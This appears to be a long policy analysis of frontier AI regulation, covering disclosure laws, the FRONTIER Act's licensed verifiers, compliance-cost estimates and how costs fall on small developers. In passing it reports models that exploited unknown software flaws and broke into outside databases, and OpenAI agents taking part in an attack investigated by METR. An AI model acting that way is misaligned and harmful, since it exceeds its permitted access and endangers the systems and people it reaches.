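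In *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) draw the opposite lesson. They cite the legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman, who consider this kind of presidential regulation less transparent, accountable and stable than a statute. Ramzanali and Lenhart want Congress to create an expert agency that would enforce testing and disclosure, along with rules on competition and data protection.

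Their reply works only if the new law also limits existing government powers. TechCentral notes that Hassabis's standards body would leave export controls in place, so an administration could still shut down a model that had passed every test. The same would be true of Amodei's agency unless Congress wrote the law to prevent it.

### The evidence dilemma

Supporters of putting disclosure first start from a problem of timing. A legislature may write the wrong tests into law if it acts early, but if it waits for proof, that proof may come from a disaster. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, calls this the evidence dilemma. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 even though he agreed that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and a California State Assembly analysis uses the same term for his reasoning.

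The proposed solution is to pass rules that produce evidence. Under "trust but verify", companies design their own safety practices, because they have most of the expertise, and publish the evidence behind them. Officials then check the claims. Bommasani and colleagues suggest doing this by protecting whistleblowers, giving legal safe harbours to outside researchers who test models, and setting up a system for reporting harm after release. Because the science of AI evaluation is immature, they would also let legislators count simulations, historical cases and reasoned predictions as evidence, as well as observed harm. Their report endorsed no particular bill, but Ziosi and colleagues trace the logic of SB 53 to it.

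Some people wary of regulation also support this approach. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), by John Bailey, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Will Rinehart, the critic of official cost estimates, also works at AEI. Some supporters now work for companies the approach would affect. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-led the California report and helped write Carnegie's, has joined Anthropic, and Ball, an adviser on the Carnegie report, has joined OpenAI.

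Requiring disclosure before testing works better if little harm is likely in the meantime, legislators learn a great deal from companies' reports, and a bad testing law would be hard to repeal, but worse if dangerous abilities appear within months and companies reveal little. Amodei changed his mind on roughly these grounds. In 2023 and 2024, he writes, nobody knew what form the risks would take or how best to test for them, so a law might have imposed pointless requirements and missed the real dangers. Anthropic therefore supported the disclosure laws in California, New York and Illinois. After Mythos Preview, Amodei decided the risks were clear enough for binding tests.

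Ziosi and colleagues, writing five months after Amodei, also describe the risks as serious and documented, citing models that exploited unknown software flaws and broke into outside databases. Yet they defend SB 53 as a first step. They want California to build up its capacity to evaluate models, collect more information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. Much of their remaining disagreement with Amodei is about whether anyone can yet run a test good enough to justify blocking a release.

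*Radical Optionality*, a set of policy recommendations, argues that if transformative AI may arrive soon, almost anything that slightly improves the odds of a good outcome is worth doing. It therefore recommends that governments build up reporting systems and expertise now, without creating large barriers to innovation. The same premise could just as easily justify licensing, unless licensing made a good outcome less likely.

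One objection to disclosure is that a company can publish a reassuring document that nobody checks. Bommasani and colleagues anticipated this when they wrote that "transparency alone is insufficient" and recalled how tobacco companies distorted public understanding despite the available evidence. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) quotes that passage in criticising the Californian law. The advocacy group argues that, without a strong requirement for outside verification, the state might enforce the law only against fairly egregious violations. Most supporters of disclosure accept the objection and propose outside audits.

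### Private verification and the FRONTIER Act

Ball would leave much of the checking to private organisations such as METR, Apollo Research and the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which would inspect the biggest developers to see whether their claims were true. He would also make disclosure rules like those in the states a national standard and fund specialised government testing for national security risks. The non-profit Fathom has promoted a more formal version, the independent verification organisation, and one of its staff argues for it in the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*. The idea is now central to the FRONTIER Act in Congress.

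The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a US House of Representatives bill, creates three tiers of developer. Developers in each higher tier must also meet the duties of the tier below.

| Tier | Threshold | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model above 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model; report serious incidents within 72 hours, or 24 if lives are in danger |
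| Large | More than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over 36 months | Publish and follow a safety framework; pay for a yearly outside audit of compliance; register with the government |
| Very large | More than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over 36 months | Retain a licensed verifier, which reports at least every six months |

The bill separates two checks that are often both called "audits". A yearly auditor checks whether a company followed its own plan, as in Illinois, while a licensed verifier judges whether the plan and the safeguards are good enough. King, a researcher at the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, praises the bill for licensing organisations to make that judgement instead of writing technical standards into law, because methods can then change with the technology.

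A verifier sends its report to the company and the government at the same time. The company has 14 days to explain what it will do about any problems, and the verifier then has seven days to say whether the response is adequate. The bill fines companies up to $1 million a day for refusing access or failing to respond. It sets no separate fine for rejecting the verifier's advice, although regulations could make some corrections compulsory.

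The bill requires no approval before release, but it lets the commerce secretary, a political appointee, block a model. If the verifier finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the secretary within 72 hours. The secretary can then suspend the model's development, release or internal use after making a written finding. The secretary must consult the official who oversees the verifiers but does not need that official's agreement.

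The standard that verifiers apply may be weaker than it sounds. A company meets it when a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking account of the size and probability of both. A model with $200 billion in expected benefits and a one-in-ten chance of causing $1 trillion in damage has an expected harm of $100 billion. On a simple reading it passes, even if a $1 billion safeguard would halve the risk. A standard that required every safeguard worth more than its cost would make the company add this one.

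### Auditors paid by the companies they audit

A verifier that depends on a developer's fees has a reason to be lenient, because a strict one may lose the contract. The problem already exists on a small scale. When METR investigated an incident at the AI company Hugging Face involving OpenAI's agents, it used about $400,000 in free computing credits from OpenAI, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). METR also used a model from the same family as one that had taken part in the attack.

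Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer may pay its yearly auditor but may not make the fee depend on the result, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. Verifiers must show that they are independent of the AI industry and disclose their funding sources. The government must revoke a verifier's licence if models the verifier approved turn out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the verifier had identified the problem and the developer ignored it. Fathom argues that competing verifiers would improve their methods because they could lose their licences if their work failed.

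That threat is weakest for catastrophic risks, where it matters most, because catastrophes are rare and a lenient verifier could approve risky models for years before anything exposed it. Competition among verifiers could also lower standards, since the developer chooses the verifier and can pick a lenient one. And the bill protects licensed verifiers from almost all lawsuits over catastrophic harm. A victim would have to prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence, so a verifier that was only careless would face little risk of liability. Hassabis's single standards body avoids the competition problem, because a developer that disliked its findings could not switch to another verifier.

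In *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) proposes that government examiners do the checking first. Private verifiers would assist them once the market was strong enough to resist capture by the industry, and the government would always make the final decision. The group's main reason is that no independent market for such checks yet exists. The Institute for Security and Technology makes a similar point about OpenAI's proposal, which relies on assessors and definitions that do not yet exist. California's legislature has tried to start such a market with SB 813. The bill, which the legislature had passed by early September 2026, requires the state to certify verification organisations by January 2028.

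Brookings' *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance* proposes that approved private auditors examine every frontier model against standards from a neutral technical agency, and that a government body issue licences based on their work. The auditors would supply the expertise that a new agency lacks, but Ball's objection to concentrated power would apply to the licensing body.

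## What compliance costs a frontier developer

Supporters of mandatory testing say it costs almost nothing compared with building a model, while opponents warn of costs in the billions. Both sides rely on forecasts made for a draft law, a proposed regulation, or rules that mostly apply to other companies. The forecasts for frontier models put the direct cost between tens of thousands of dollars and a few million. They leave out what a developer spends or gives up when a test reveals a danger, which can be far more than the cost of the test.

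### The Future Society's estimate, line by line

The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit, published its *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* in December 2023, shortly before the final round of negotiations on the Act. The analysis estimated the cost of complying with Article 28b, a set of duties that the European Parliament wanted to impose on developers of general-purpose models. They would have had to reduce foreseeable risks, involve independent experts in evaluating the model, write technical documentation and run a quality management system (internal procedures for ensuring and recording compliance).

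The estimate covers only work that the law would have added. For a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, it has three parts:

- **Internal evaluation, €362,500.** Five extra staff work full-time for three months. Three are operations and legal officers on €200,000 a year, and two are researchers on €424,906, the highest salary The Future Society found in a job advertisement. A quarter of their combined annual pay is €362,453.
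- **External evaluation, €101,162.** An outside expert works for ten days at $3,000 a day, or about €27,600. The evaluator's other costs add €30,000, and a month's work by the developer's own staff adds about €34,400. That makes €92,000 per evaluation. The Future Society then adds 10%, because it expects one model in ten to fail and need a second evaluation.
- **Documentation and quality management, €360,000.** About €30,000 pays for the documents and €330,000 for the management system.

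The compliance cost totals €823,662. The Future Society compares it with an investment of €60.7 million, made up of €19.2 million for hardware, €41.4 million for a year's staff costs and less than €0.1 million for electricity. The compliance cost is 1.36% of that investment. The published figure is 1.34% because it expresses the compliance cost as a share of the investment and compliance cost combined.

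For a model a hundred times larger, The Future Society assumes that internal evaluation takes 5.3 months instead of three and that each outside evaluation takes three months instead of one. It also expects nine in ten such models to fail the first outside evaluation.

| | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Internal evaluation | €362,500 | €644,042 |
| External evaluation | €101,162 | €410,201 |
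| Documentation and quality management | €360,000 | €360,000 |
| **Total compliance cost** | **€823,662** | **€1,414,243** |
| Hardware | €19.2 million | €1,942 million |
| Staff for one year | €41.4 million | €41.4 million |
| Electricity | €0.1 million | €8.7 million |
| **Total investment** | **€60.7 million** | **€1,993 million** |
| **Compliance as a share** | **1.34%** | **0.07%** |

The compliance cost rises by a factor of 1.7 between the two columns, and the investment rises by a factor of 33. Almost all of the increase in investment is hardware, so the 0.07% figure depends heavily on how one counts the chips.

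### What the estimate gets wrong

The Future Society, which wanted regulation, used its result to recommend stricter duties than the negotiators were then considering. It said "with great confidence" that these duties would not hinder innovation. A low ratio of paperwork to investment cannot support that much confidence, because the ratio does not account for delayed releases.

Some of the estimate's assumptions may overstate the cost of compliance. It used San Francisco salaries, which it put at two to three times European ones. It also included the full cost of a quality management system for each model, though a company could build one system and reuse it.

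Other choices lower the estimate. The Future Society priced only part of Article 28b, which legislators never adopted in that form. The article would also have required developers to vet their training data, secure their models against attack and reduce the risks they found, but the estimate has no separate line for any of these. The documentation figure comes from the European Commission's 2021 assessment of high-risk AI systems, such as hiring tools. The Future Society reasoned that a general-purpose model would need more documents but Article 28b required less detail, and assumed that these differences cancelled out.

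The price of outside evaluation is also a guess. Academics and non-profits did most of this work in 2023, so The Future Society had no market rate to use. It borrowed from product certification, where it found fees from €4,500 for low-voltage equipment to €55,000 for construction products. If experts charged $10,000 a day instead of $3,000, the estimate for the largest model would rise by about $400,000. The estimate also leaves out computing power. METR used $400,000 in computing credits to investigate the Hugging Face incident, nearly as much as The Future Society's whole budget for the outside evaluation of a 10²⁶ FLOP model.

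### A smaller denominator

The Future Society counted the full purchase price of the hardware, arguing that raising the capital was the main obstacle to building such a model and that cloud companies often lacked large enough clusters to rent out. But a developer still owns the chips when training ends and can use them to train its next model or serve customers, so assigning their full price to one model understates compliance's share of the cost.

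If the developer charges only a fifth of the hardware cost to the model, the investment at 10²⁶ FLOP falls to €439 million, and compliance rises from 0.07% to 0.32% of it. A narrower measure counts only the training run. *SB 53 FAQs*, an explainer on an earlier version of the Californian bill, cites expert estimates that a run of this size would cost in the "high tens of millions of dollars". The compliance bill of €1.4 million, or about $1.5 million, would be 1.9% of an $80 million run. This measure understates the investment because it omits researchers' salaries and earlier experiments.

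Spending by the largest developers has grown since 2023, and the training run for a leading model in 2026 may be well above the legal threshold. Neither OpenAI nor xAI had disclosed the cost of its largest runs when the explainer was published, so the $1 billion model in the table is hypothetical. The last two rows use the spending thresholds in the FRONTIER Act.

| What the $1.5 million is compared with | Share |
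|---|---|
| Full investment, with all hardware charged to one model | 0.07% |
| The same investment, with a fifth of the hardware | 0.32% |
| An $80 million training run alone | 1.9% |
| A model that costs $1 billion to train | 0.15% |
| A developer spending $1 billion on AI over three years, with one new model a year | 0.45% |
| A developer spending $10 billion over three years, with four new models a year | 0.18% |

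If The Future Society underestimated the cost of compliance by a factor of ten, compliance would still add only 1.5% to the cost of a $1 billion model, a small direct cost for the leading companies. It would add 19% to the cost of an $80 million run, which would matter to a developer that had raised just enough money for the run.

### The US government's 333 hours

A second forecast covers only reporting. In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Commerce Department, proposed that companies report every quarter on training runs above 10²⁶ operations and very large computing clusters. Companies would then have 30 days to answer the bureau's questions about their plans, security, ownership of model weights and safety test results. The proposal (Federal Register, 2024) did not require companies to run any tests. It relied on Executive Order 14110, which Trump revoked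 four months later.

The bureau estimated a total burden of 5,000 hours a year for all new respondents, and put the number of companies above its thresholds at "between zero and 15". The average would be at least 333 hours per company, if there were 15, and 1,000 hours if there were five. The bureau gave no dollar figure, but at $250 an hour, a generous rate for a mix of lawyers and engineers, 333 hours would cost about $83,000 and 1,000 hours would cost $250,000.

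Trade associations objected that the figure was too low. CCIA (2024), which represents computer and communications companies, wrote that it "vastly underestimates" the work. SIIA (2024), a software industry association, said that its members' experience suggested considerably more time. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *CTEC Comments AI Models Computing Commerce Final* (2024) drew on a survey of members and explained that the hours would go to gathering information from the teams that run a company's computing infrastructure, build its models, test them and forecast customer demand, and from the lawyers who support each team.

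That explanation is plausible, but none of the three associations offered its own number. The Chamber also described 333 hours as the bureau's maximum, when it is the minimum average. All three used the objection to ask for less frequent reports, once or twice a year, so they had a reason to stress the burden. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, asked for more reporting. Its comment, *BIS Rule for Establishment of Reporting Requirements*, proposed that companies disclose unforeseen behaviour by their models within a week of discovering it.

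One critic, Peko Wan, co-chief executive of the crypto-payments company Pundi X, put staff costs at $570,000 to $815,500 a year, according to PYMNTS's *Proposed Commerce Dept AI Rule Could Hike Costs for Small Businesses*. At $250 an hour, that would pay for about 2,300 to 3,300 hours, seven to ten times the bureau's average. Wan was speaking about start-ups and small businesses, but the bureau expected the rule to apply only to well-resourced technology companies.

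Official estimates of this kind have a poor record. GAO's *Paperwork Reduction Act* (2018), a review by Congress's audit office, examined 200 federal requests for information from the public, the 50 most burdensome at each of four agencies. In 76 cases the agency had not converted its estimate of hours into dollars. Agencies relied on professional judgement where they lacked data. They recorded extra consultation with the public in 113 cases, but only six of those records showed any discussion of the hours.

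GAO's findings give reason to doubt the 333-hour estimate, but not to assume the true number is higher. One agency underestimated a burden by as much as $270 million, while another overestimated one by more than 12 million hours. The four agencies did not include the Commerce Department, and GAO chose the largest requests, which go to far more respondents than 15 technology companies.

### Asking chatbots for the answer

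In March 2025, Rinehart tried another method. He prompted three chatbots to act as compliance officers at a company covered by the Commerce rule and estimate how many hours the first year of compliance would take. ChatGPT's estimate was 280 hours, Grok's was 380 and Claude's was 1,140. He concluded that the chatbots' cost estimates were consistently much higher than the government's, and that officials might be systematically underestimating costs.

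His results for the first year of the Commerce rule do not support that conclusion. One chatbot's estimate is 16% below the official figure, another is 14% above it, and only Claude's is far from it. Six months later he wrote, more cautiously, that the chatbots usually came close to official first-year figures but predicted higher costs in later years.

Officials can use the exercise as a checklist. Rinehart reports that Claude included detailed categories for staff training and technical evaluation, and an official who had forgotten either could add it. The range of answers also shows how much the estimates depend on assumptions about the company. But the chatbots had no time sheets from a frontier developer, so their agreement or disagreement with the bureau is not evidence about real hours. The official estimate may also have been in their training data, since the proposal had been public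 for six months.

Rinehart took the idea partly from research by Park and colleagues, who used language models to simulate the attitudes of 1,052 people. They interviewed each person at length, then checked the simulation against that person's own answers. Rinehart's simulated compliance officers had no real counterparts to check against. A researcher could test his method by interviewing the staff who prepare SB 53 reports, simulating their work, and comparing the results with their recorded hours.

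He also applied the method to New York's RAISE Act. AEI's *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic* estimates that compliance would take 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year, "effectively requiring a full-time employee", and 280 to 1,600 hours in each later year. At $250 an hour, the first year would cost about $270,000 to $700,000. A company with $500 million in revenue, the threshold for the heavier duties, would spend at most 0.14% of it. These estimates are for the stricter 2025 text, not the final version.

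In *The Hidden Price Tag of California's AI Oversight Bill*, Rinehart (2025) asked four chatbots to estimate the cost of complying with a Californian bill on automated decisions. Their ten-year estimates for one company ranged from $620,000 to $8.3 million. He noted errors in some of the calculations. For instance, Grok listed wages that average about $80 an hour but then used $70 and $65. He called the results rough estimates and said that his economy-wide totals were sure to exceed the real impact.

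### Billions of dollars, for a privacy law

The largest cost figures in the debate come from California's privacy regulations. These require some businesses to audit their cybersecurity, assess the risks of processing personal data, and let people opt out when software makes important decisions about them. The regulations can apply to a shop that sells customer data even if it has never trained an AI model.

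*Standardized Regulatory Impact Assessment* (Behnke, Chang and colleagues, 2024), written for the California Privacy Protection Agency (CPPA), estimated the cost of the first draft of the rules. Rinehart quotes its first-year figures, which add up to about $3.4 billion. Cybersecurity audits accounted for $2 billion of that, the rules on automated decisions for $835 million and risk assessments for $207 million.

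The agency then narrowed the regulations. CPPA's *Final Statement of Reasons* lowers the estimated ten-year cost from $9.725 billion to $4.835 billion. Cybersecurity audits make up 71% of the new total and risk assessments 13%. The rules on automated decisions, the part closest to AI policy, make up 9%, or $448 million. These automated-decision rules now apply to an estimated 5,233 businesses, at an average cost of about $86,000 each over the decade.

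Part of the reduction came from correcting the baseline. Existing law already required businesses to take reasonable security measures, so the agency decided it should not have attributed the full cost of that work to the new rules. The same correction would apply to frontier developers to the extent that they would test their models anyway.

The revised figure is still uncertain. The agency based several reductions on its "knowledge and expertise", and the business lobby CalChamber called the agency's economic analysis "paper-thin". The estimated benefits, which come from preventing cybercrime, rose from $186 billion to $282 billion even though the agency had weakened some requirements and delayed others. CPPA's *Economic and Fiscal Impact Statement* puts a typical business's ongoing cost at $20,431 a year, while the agency's final statement puts it at $19,750.

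Rinehart's much larger totals are too high for a separate reason, as they are about nine times what his own inputs add up to. Using the original official numbers, he put the ten-year cost of the automated-decision rules at $18 billion to $28 billion. But the inputs he quotes, $835 million in the first year and $125 million to $250 million in each later year, add up to between $2 billion and $3.1 billion over ten years, and discounting future costs would lower the total. His estimate is also at least $8 billion more than the agency's original estimate for all the regulations together.

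Even a correct total would not apply to frontier models, because the privacy regulations cover 52,326 businesses by the state's count, while SB 53 covers at most eight by Brookings' estimate. If eight developers each spent 2,810 hours a year on compliance, the top of Rinehart's range for RAISE, at $250 an hour, their combined cost would be $5.6 million a year.

### What the laws now in force would add

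The Future Society's three line items help separate the costs of the current laws, though they are only as reliable as their assumptions. SB 53 and the final RAISE Act do not require an outside evaluator, so only the items for internal evaluation and documentation apply. For a 10²⁶ FLOP model, these total about €1 million ($1.1 million), excluding New York's charge for its new office. The California Legislature's fiscal analysis of SB 53 estimates the state's costs instead, such as enforcing whistleblower protections.

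The Illinois audits need not involve testing a model, so the work may resemble the product certification that The Future Society used as a guide. Practitioners quoted fees of up to €100,000 for that certification. Scarce auditors could charge much more, but a fee of $1 million would be only 0.2% of revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold.

The EU requires evaluation by law, so the cost of complying there should be closer to The Future Society's full total. It could exceed that total if the AI Office asks for repeated tests or for access to the model, because each request takes up engineers' time and computing power. A developer covered by all four laws could reuse most of its tests and documents, so its total cost would be less than the sum of complying with each law separately.

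These costs recur with each new model or each year, so the total depends partly on how often a developer releases models. A company that released ten models a year and repeated The Future Society's full procedure for each would spend $15 million a year. These sums don't measure the burden on a smaller company.

### The cost of acting on a result

A test for hacking ability costs the same whether the model passes or fails, but a bad result can lead to further costs. The developer may have to filter the training data, retrain the model, restrict who can use it, or hold it back, and some of these steps make the product less useful.

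Changing a model to make it safer can reduce its capabilities, and this loss is separate from the expense of testing. Before releasing its open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, the Chinese developer Moonshot removed material on cyberattacks from the training data to limit misuse. The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The change to the training data caused this drop, and a budget for evaluators and documents would not include it.

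The 9.5-point loss made the model less useful to criminals, as intended, but also to security teams that look for the same flaws in order to repair them. The previous Kimi model had scored 33%, so the filtered model kept about five-sixths of the improvement. The loss is hard to price without knowing whether the filter also weakened ordinary programming and how many customers chose another model because of it. If security work would have brought in $200 million a year and a tenth of those customers left, the developer would lose $20 million a year, about 13 times The Future Society's estimate for testing and documenting the model.

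The expected cost of a testing rule to a developer is therefore the cost of the test plus the chance of a bad result multiplied by the cost of responding to it. With a $1.5 million test, a one-in-ten chance of a bad result and a $50 million response, the total is $6.5 million, and more than three-quarters of it comes from the response. The Future Society expected 90% of the largest models to fail their first outside evaluation and all of them to pass the second. Its estimate included the cost of the second evaluation but not the cost of whatever the developer changed in between. Some of those changes might only involve rewriting a document. If the changes cost $50 million for each model that failed, the expected total would be $46.5 million per model, about 30 times the published estimate.

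How much of the cost of a developer's safety measures counts as a compliance cost depends on the law. Under the state acts, a company that would have filtered its data anyway bears no additional cost for doing so. The European Commission or a licensing agency could require changes that a developer would not have chosen, and their cost would depend more on the regulator's judgement than on the price of a test.

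Supporters who credit testing with making models safer also have to count the cost of making them safer. If developers change nothing after a test, the rule costs about as little as The Future Society estimated, but it prevents harm only through what outsiders do with the published results. When opponents count lost capability against regulation, they have to credit regulation with the attacks it prevents.

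## How the costs fall on large and small developers

Much compliance work costs about the same for small and large developers, so it takes a larger share of a small developer's budget. Economists call such costs regressive. Legislators can offset this by exempting small developers, but they must then choose what the exemption threshold should measure, and exempt firms still bear some costs.

### One bill at four sizes of model

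The pattern is clear in The Future Society's estimate of how much the European Parliament's draft rules would have added to the cost of a model.

| Computing power used in training | Investment | Compliance cost | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | €60.7 million | €0.82 million | 1.34% |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | €234.5 million | €0.98 million | 0.42% |
| GPT-4, about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP | €456.5 million | €1.03 million | 0.22% |
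| 10²⁶ FLOP | €1,992.5 million | €1.41 million | 0.07% |

From the top row to the bottom, investment grows about 33-fold and the compliance cost about 1.7-fold, or roughly 11% for each doubling of investment. If the cost had grown in proportion to investment, the developer of the largest model would pay €27 million. Documentation and quality management cost €360,000 in every row, which is 44% of the smallest total and 25% of the largest.

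Compliance could take a larger share of a real start-up's investment than the top row shows. The Future Society assumed that every developer spends €41.4 million a year on staff, a figure it derived from half of OpenAI's 2022 payroll. If the developer of the 10²⁴ model had a tenth of those staff costs, it would spend 3.5% of its investment on compliance. If it also attributed only a fifth of its hardware costs to this model, the share would reach 10%.

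No law now in force imposes these duties on a model of that size. The EU's heavier duties begin at 10²⁵ FLOP and the American state laws at 10²⁶, so both exempt the developers for whom the share would be largest. Above the thresholds, compliance still takes a larger share of revenue from smaller companies. The evaluation and documentation that the state laws imply would cost about $1.1 million, which is 0.2% of revenue for a company with sales of $500 million and 0.002% for one with sales of $50 billion.

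### What a smaller frontier developer still has to do

A developer that crosses the computing threshold but not the revenue threshold has few duties. California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) assigns each duty either to every "frontier developer" or only to a "large" one, and New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* divides duties the same way. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* sets out the tiers in the law Illinois signed.

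| Duty | $500 million in revenue or less | More than $500 million |
|---|---|---|
| Short report with each new model | All three states | All three states |
| Report critical safety incidents | All three states | All three states |
| Make no misleading statements about catastrophic risk | All three states | All three states |
| Protect whistleblowers | California, Illinois | California, Illinois, with an anonymous internal channel |
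| Publish and follow a risk framework; summarise risk assessments | None | All three states |
| Report on risks from internal use | None | All three states |
| Register and share the regulator's costs | None | New York, Illinois |
| Outside audit | None | Illinois |
| Fines for breaking these duties | None | All three states |

A developer that already publishes a model card, the usual technical summary of a new model, can add any missing items from the short report to that card. An engineer could do this in a day.

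Whistleblower protection is the only duty in California that could cost a small developer a lot of money to break. An employee who suffers retaliation can sue a frontier developer of any size, seek an injunction and recover legal fees. The protection covers staff who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, who may number only one or two at a start-up. New York's act has no whistleblower provisions (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

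New York's charge for its new office may be regressive among the large developers. The act divides the office's expenses into "pro rata shares" but does not define the basis for the shares. If the office cost $4 million a year and eight companies paid equally, each would owe $500,000, or 0.1% of the smallest company's revenue. Charging in proportion to revenue would avoid this.

### Staying below the line

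The duty to publish a framework applies only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. This threshold gives firms a reason to stay small, much as some French firms keep to 49 employees to avoid the labour rules that start at 50.

Developers have little reason to hold their revenue below the $500 million threshold. Suppose that crossing it costs $2.1 million a year, made up of the $1.1 million above and $1 million for the Illinois audit. A company that keeps 20 cents of profit from each extra dollar of sales recovers this with $10.5 million in new revenue. Holding back would be profitable only if its sales would otherwise fall between $500 million and about $510 million, and few growing AI companies would stay in that range for long. If heavier duties raised the cost to $50 million a year, a company might profit from staying below the threshold until it could expect sales of $750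 million.

Developers can also avoid the computing threshold by training a model with slightly less than 10²⁶ FLOP. The state laws add later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to the original run, so dividing the work into stages doesn't help. Training a small "student" model on a large model's answers is more likely to work. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 covered such models, according to Falcon Rappaport & Berkman's *New York’s RAISE Act Is Now Law*, but the final text has no equivalent clause.

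A company also could not avoid being classed as large by setting up a small subsidiary, because all three states add the revenue of a developer's affiliates, meaning any company that controls it, that it controls, or that shares its owner. A laboratory with no sales therefore counts as large if it belongs to a retail group with $10 billion in revenue. An investor with a big stake but no control is not an affiliate, so a start-up can raise billions from a technology company and still legally count as small. The California act does not define control, which leaves courts to decide how much influence an investor can have before it counts as an affiliate.

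### Revenue against computing power

A revenue threshold measures whether a company can afford the duties, while a computing threshold roughly measures whether its model could be dangerous. New York's 2025 law defined large developers by computing power, but the 2026 amendment substituted California's $500 million revenue test, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains. As a result, developers that spend heavily on training but sell little are no longer subject to most of the duties.

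The revenue test also lags because it uses revenue from the previous calendar year. A company that earns $400 million in 2027 and $4 billion in 2028 is not a large developer until 1 January 2029. Illinois then allows it another 90 days before it must hire an auditor. The delay gives a fast-growing firm time to write a framework, but its models may be in wide use for most of a year before the public can read that framework.

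The state laws define large developers by revenue, so a laboratory that raises $5 billion but sells nothing never counts as large. The spending test in Anthropic's proposed rules would cover such a laboratory, but the FRONTIER Act in Congress would not, because its second tier requires revenue as well as spending.

Computing thresholds become outdated in two ways. As chips improve, more models exceed a fixed threshold. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* gives projections of about 30 models above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Some of their developers will be small, and will then depend mainly on the revenue test for exemption. Better methods also let developers reach a given ability with less computing. If the computing required halved every year, an ability that took 10²⁶ FLOP in 2026 would take about 6 × 10²⁴ in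 2030, below both the state laws' threshold and the EU's threshold for its heavier duties.

California's legislators wrote in their findings that they wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", but that these companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks that require another law. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the law's definitions. It must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, whether the test for coverage is simple, and whether outsiders can verify the result.

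No single measure does well on all three. A developer knows its planned computing power in advance, but outsiders can only estimate it. Outsiders can easily check a listed company's revenue, but not a private company's. They could repeat the benchmarks that Demis Hassabis would use to define a frontier model, but a start-up might discover its obligations only after it had spent the money on training. If computing power triggered the short report and benchmark scores triggered the heavier duties, developers could plan for the report, and the duties would be tied more closely to danger. However, small firms would again bear some of the cost that the revenue test spares them.

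### How costs reach exempt firms

Most companies that use AI have never trained a frontier model, but frontier rules may still affect them through their suppliers and customers. The direct effect on prices should be tiny. If a developer with $10 billion in revenue passed on a $1.5 million compliance bill, a customer who spends $100,000 a year would pay another $15.

Contracts may matter more. The law firm Falcon Rappaport & Berkman expects New York businesses that the RAISE Act doesn't cover to feel its effects when they vet suppliers and manage risk. A bank that buys software from a start-up may ask which model it runs on and how that model has been tested. If a disclosure law has made the developer publish a report, the start-up can forward it instead of asking the developer or admitting that it doesn't know, so the law may save small firms some work here.

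In TechRound's *Experts Comment*, Collin Hogue-Spears of Black Duck Software, which sells security tools, says that large European buyers now demand technical documentation and statements on human oversight before they sign. He puts the total cost of compliance at under €50,000 for a five-person team that builds on another company's model. If the team fine-tunes the model to screen job applicants or score borrowers, it becomes the "provider" of a high-risk system, and he estimates €200,000 to €500,000 at the start and €80,000 to €150,000 a year. He gives no data for these figures. The higher estimates apply only to fine-tuning for high-risk uses, which would not include writing advertisements, for example.

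A company that modifies a frontier model seldom takes on the duties of a frontier developer. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines treat a company as the new provider of a general-purpose model only if its changes use more than about a third of the computing power used to train the original. In California and New York, a frontier developer must itself have used, or intend to use, enough computing power to cross the threshold. The Illinois General Assembly's definition doesn't mention the developer's own use, which leaves slightly more room to dispute whether a start-up that fine-tunes a very large open-weight model is covered.

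Having several regulators adds work for a small frontier developer, though less than the word "patchwork" suggests. After a critical safety incident, it would have to report to one office in California, one in New York and two in Illinois, but a single report written to meet the shortest deadline could serve for all four. California and New York may also accept a report made under an equivalent federal rule instead. Illinois will do so only if the federal rules also require outside audits of large developers. California and Illinois bar their cities from adding local rules.

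Firms exempt from the rules can lose the most when a developer holds back a product. In a submission to the European Commission, Meta (2026) reports significant delays, missing features and services that it never launched in Europe. A small firm that depends on such a service has no say in the decision. But Meta was asking the EU to halt new digital laws at the time, and its complaint covers all European digital regulation.

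### Developers who publish their weights

Once a company publishes a model's weights, anyone can keep a copy, so the company can't add a filter or cut off a customer who misuses the model, as it could if the model ran only on its own servers. It has to find the dangers before release or leave them in place, which is why Moonshot filtered the training data for its Kimi model.

Safety tests are also harder for open-weight developers to pass. Users can retrain an open-weight model to answer requests it used to refuse, so a valid test has to measure what the model can do without its safeguards. Good filters may make a closed model with dangerous knowledge safe enough to release, but an open-weight developer with the same model has to either remove the knowledge, which makes the model somewhat less useful, or keep the weights private. A law that held every released model to the same limit on danger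 would therefore burden open-weight developers more, even if the tests cost them no more.

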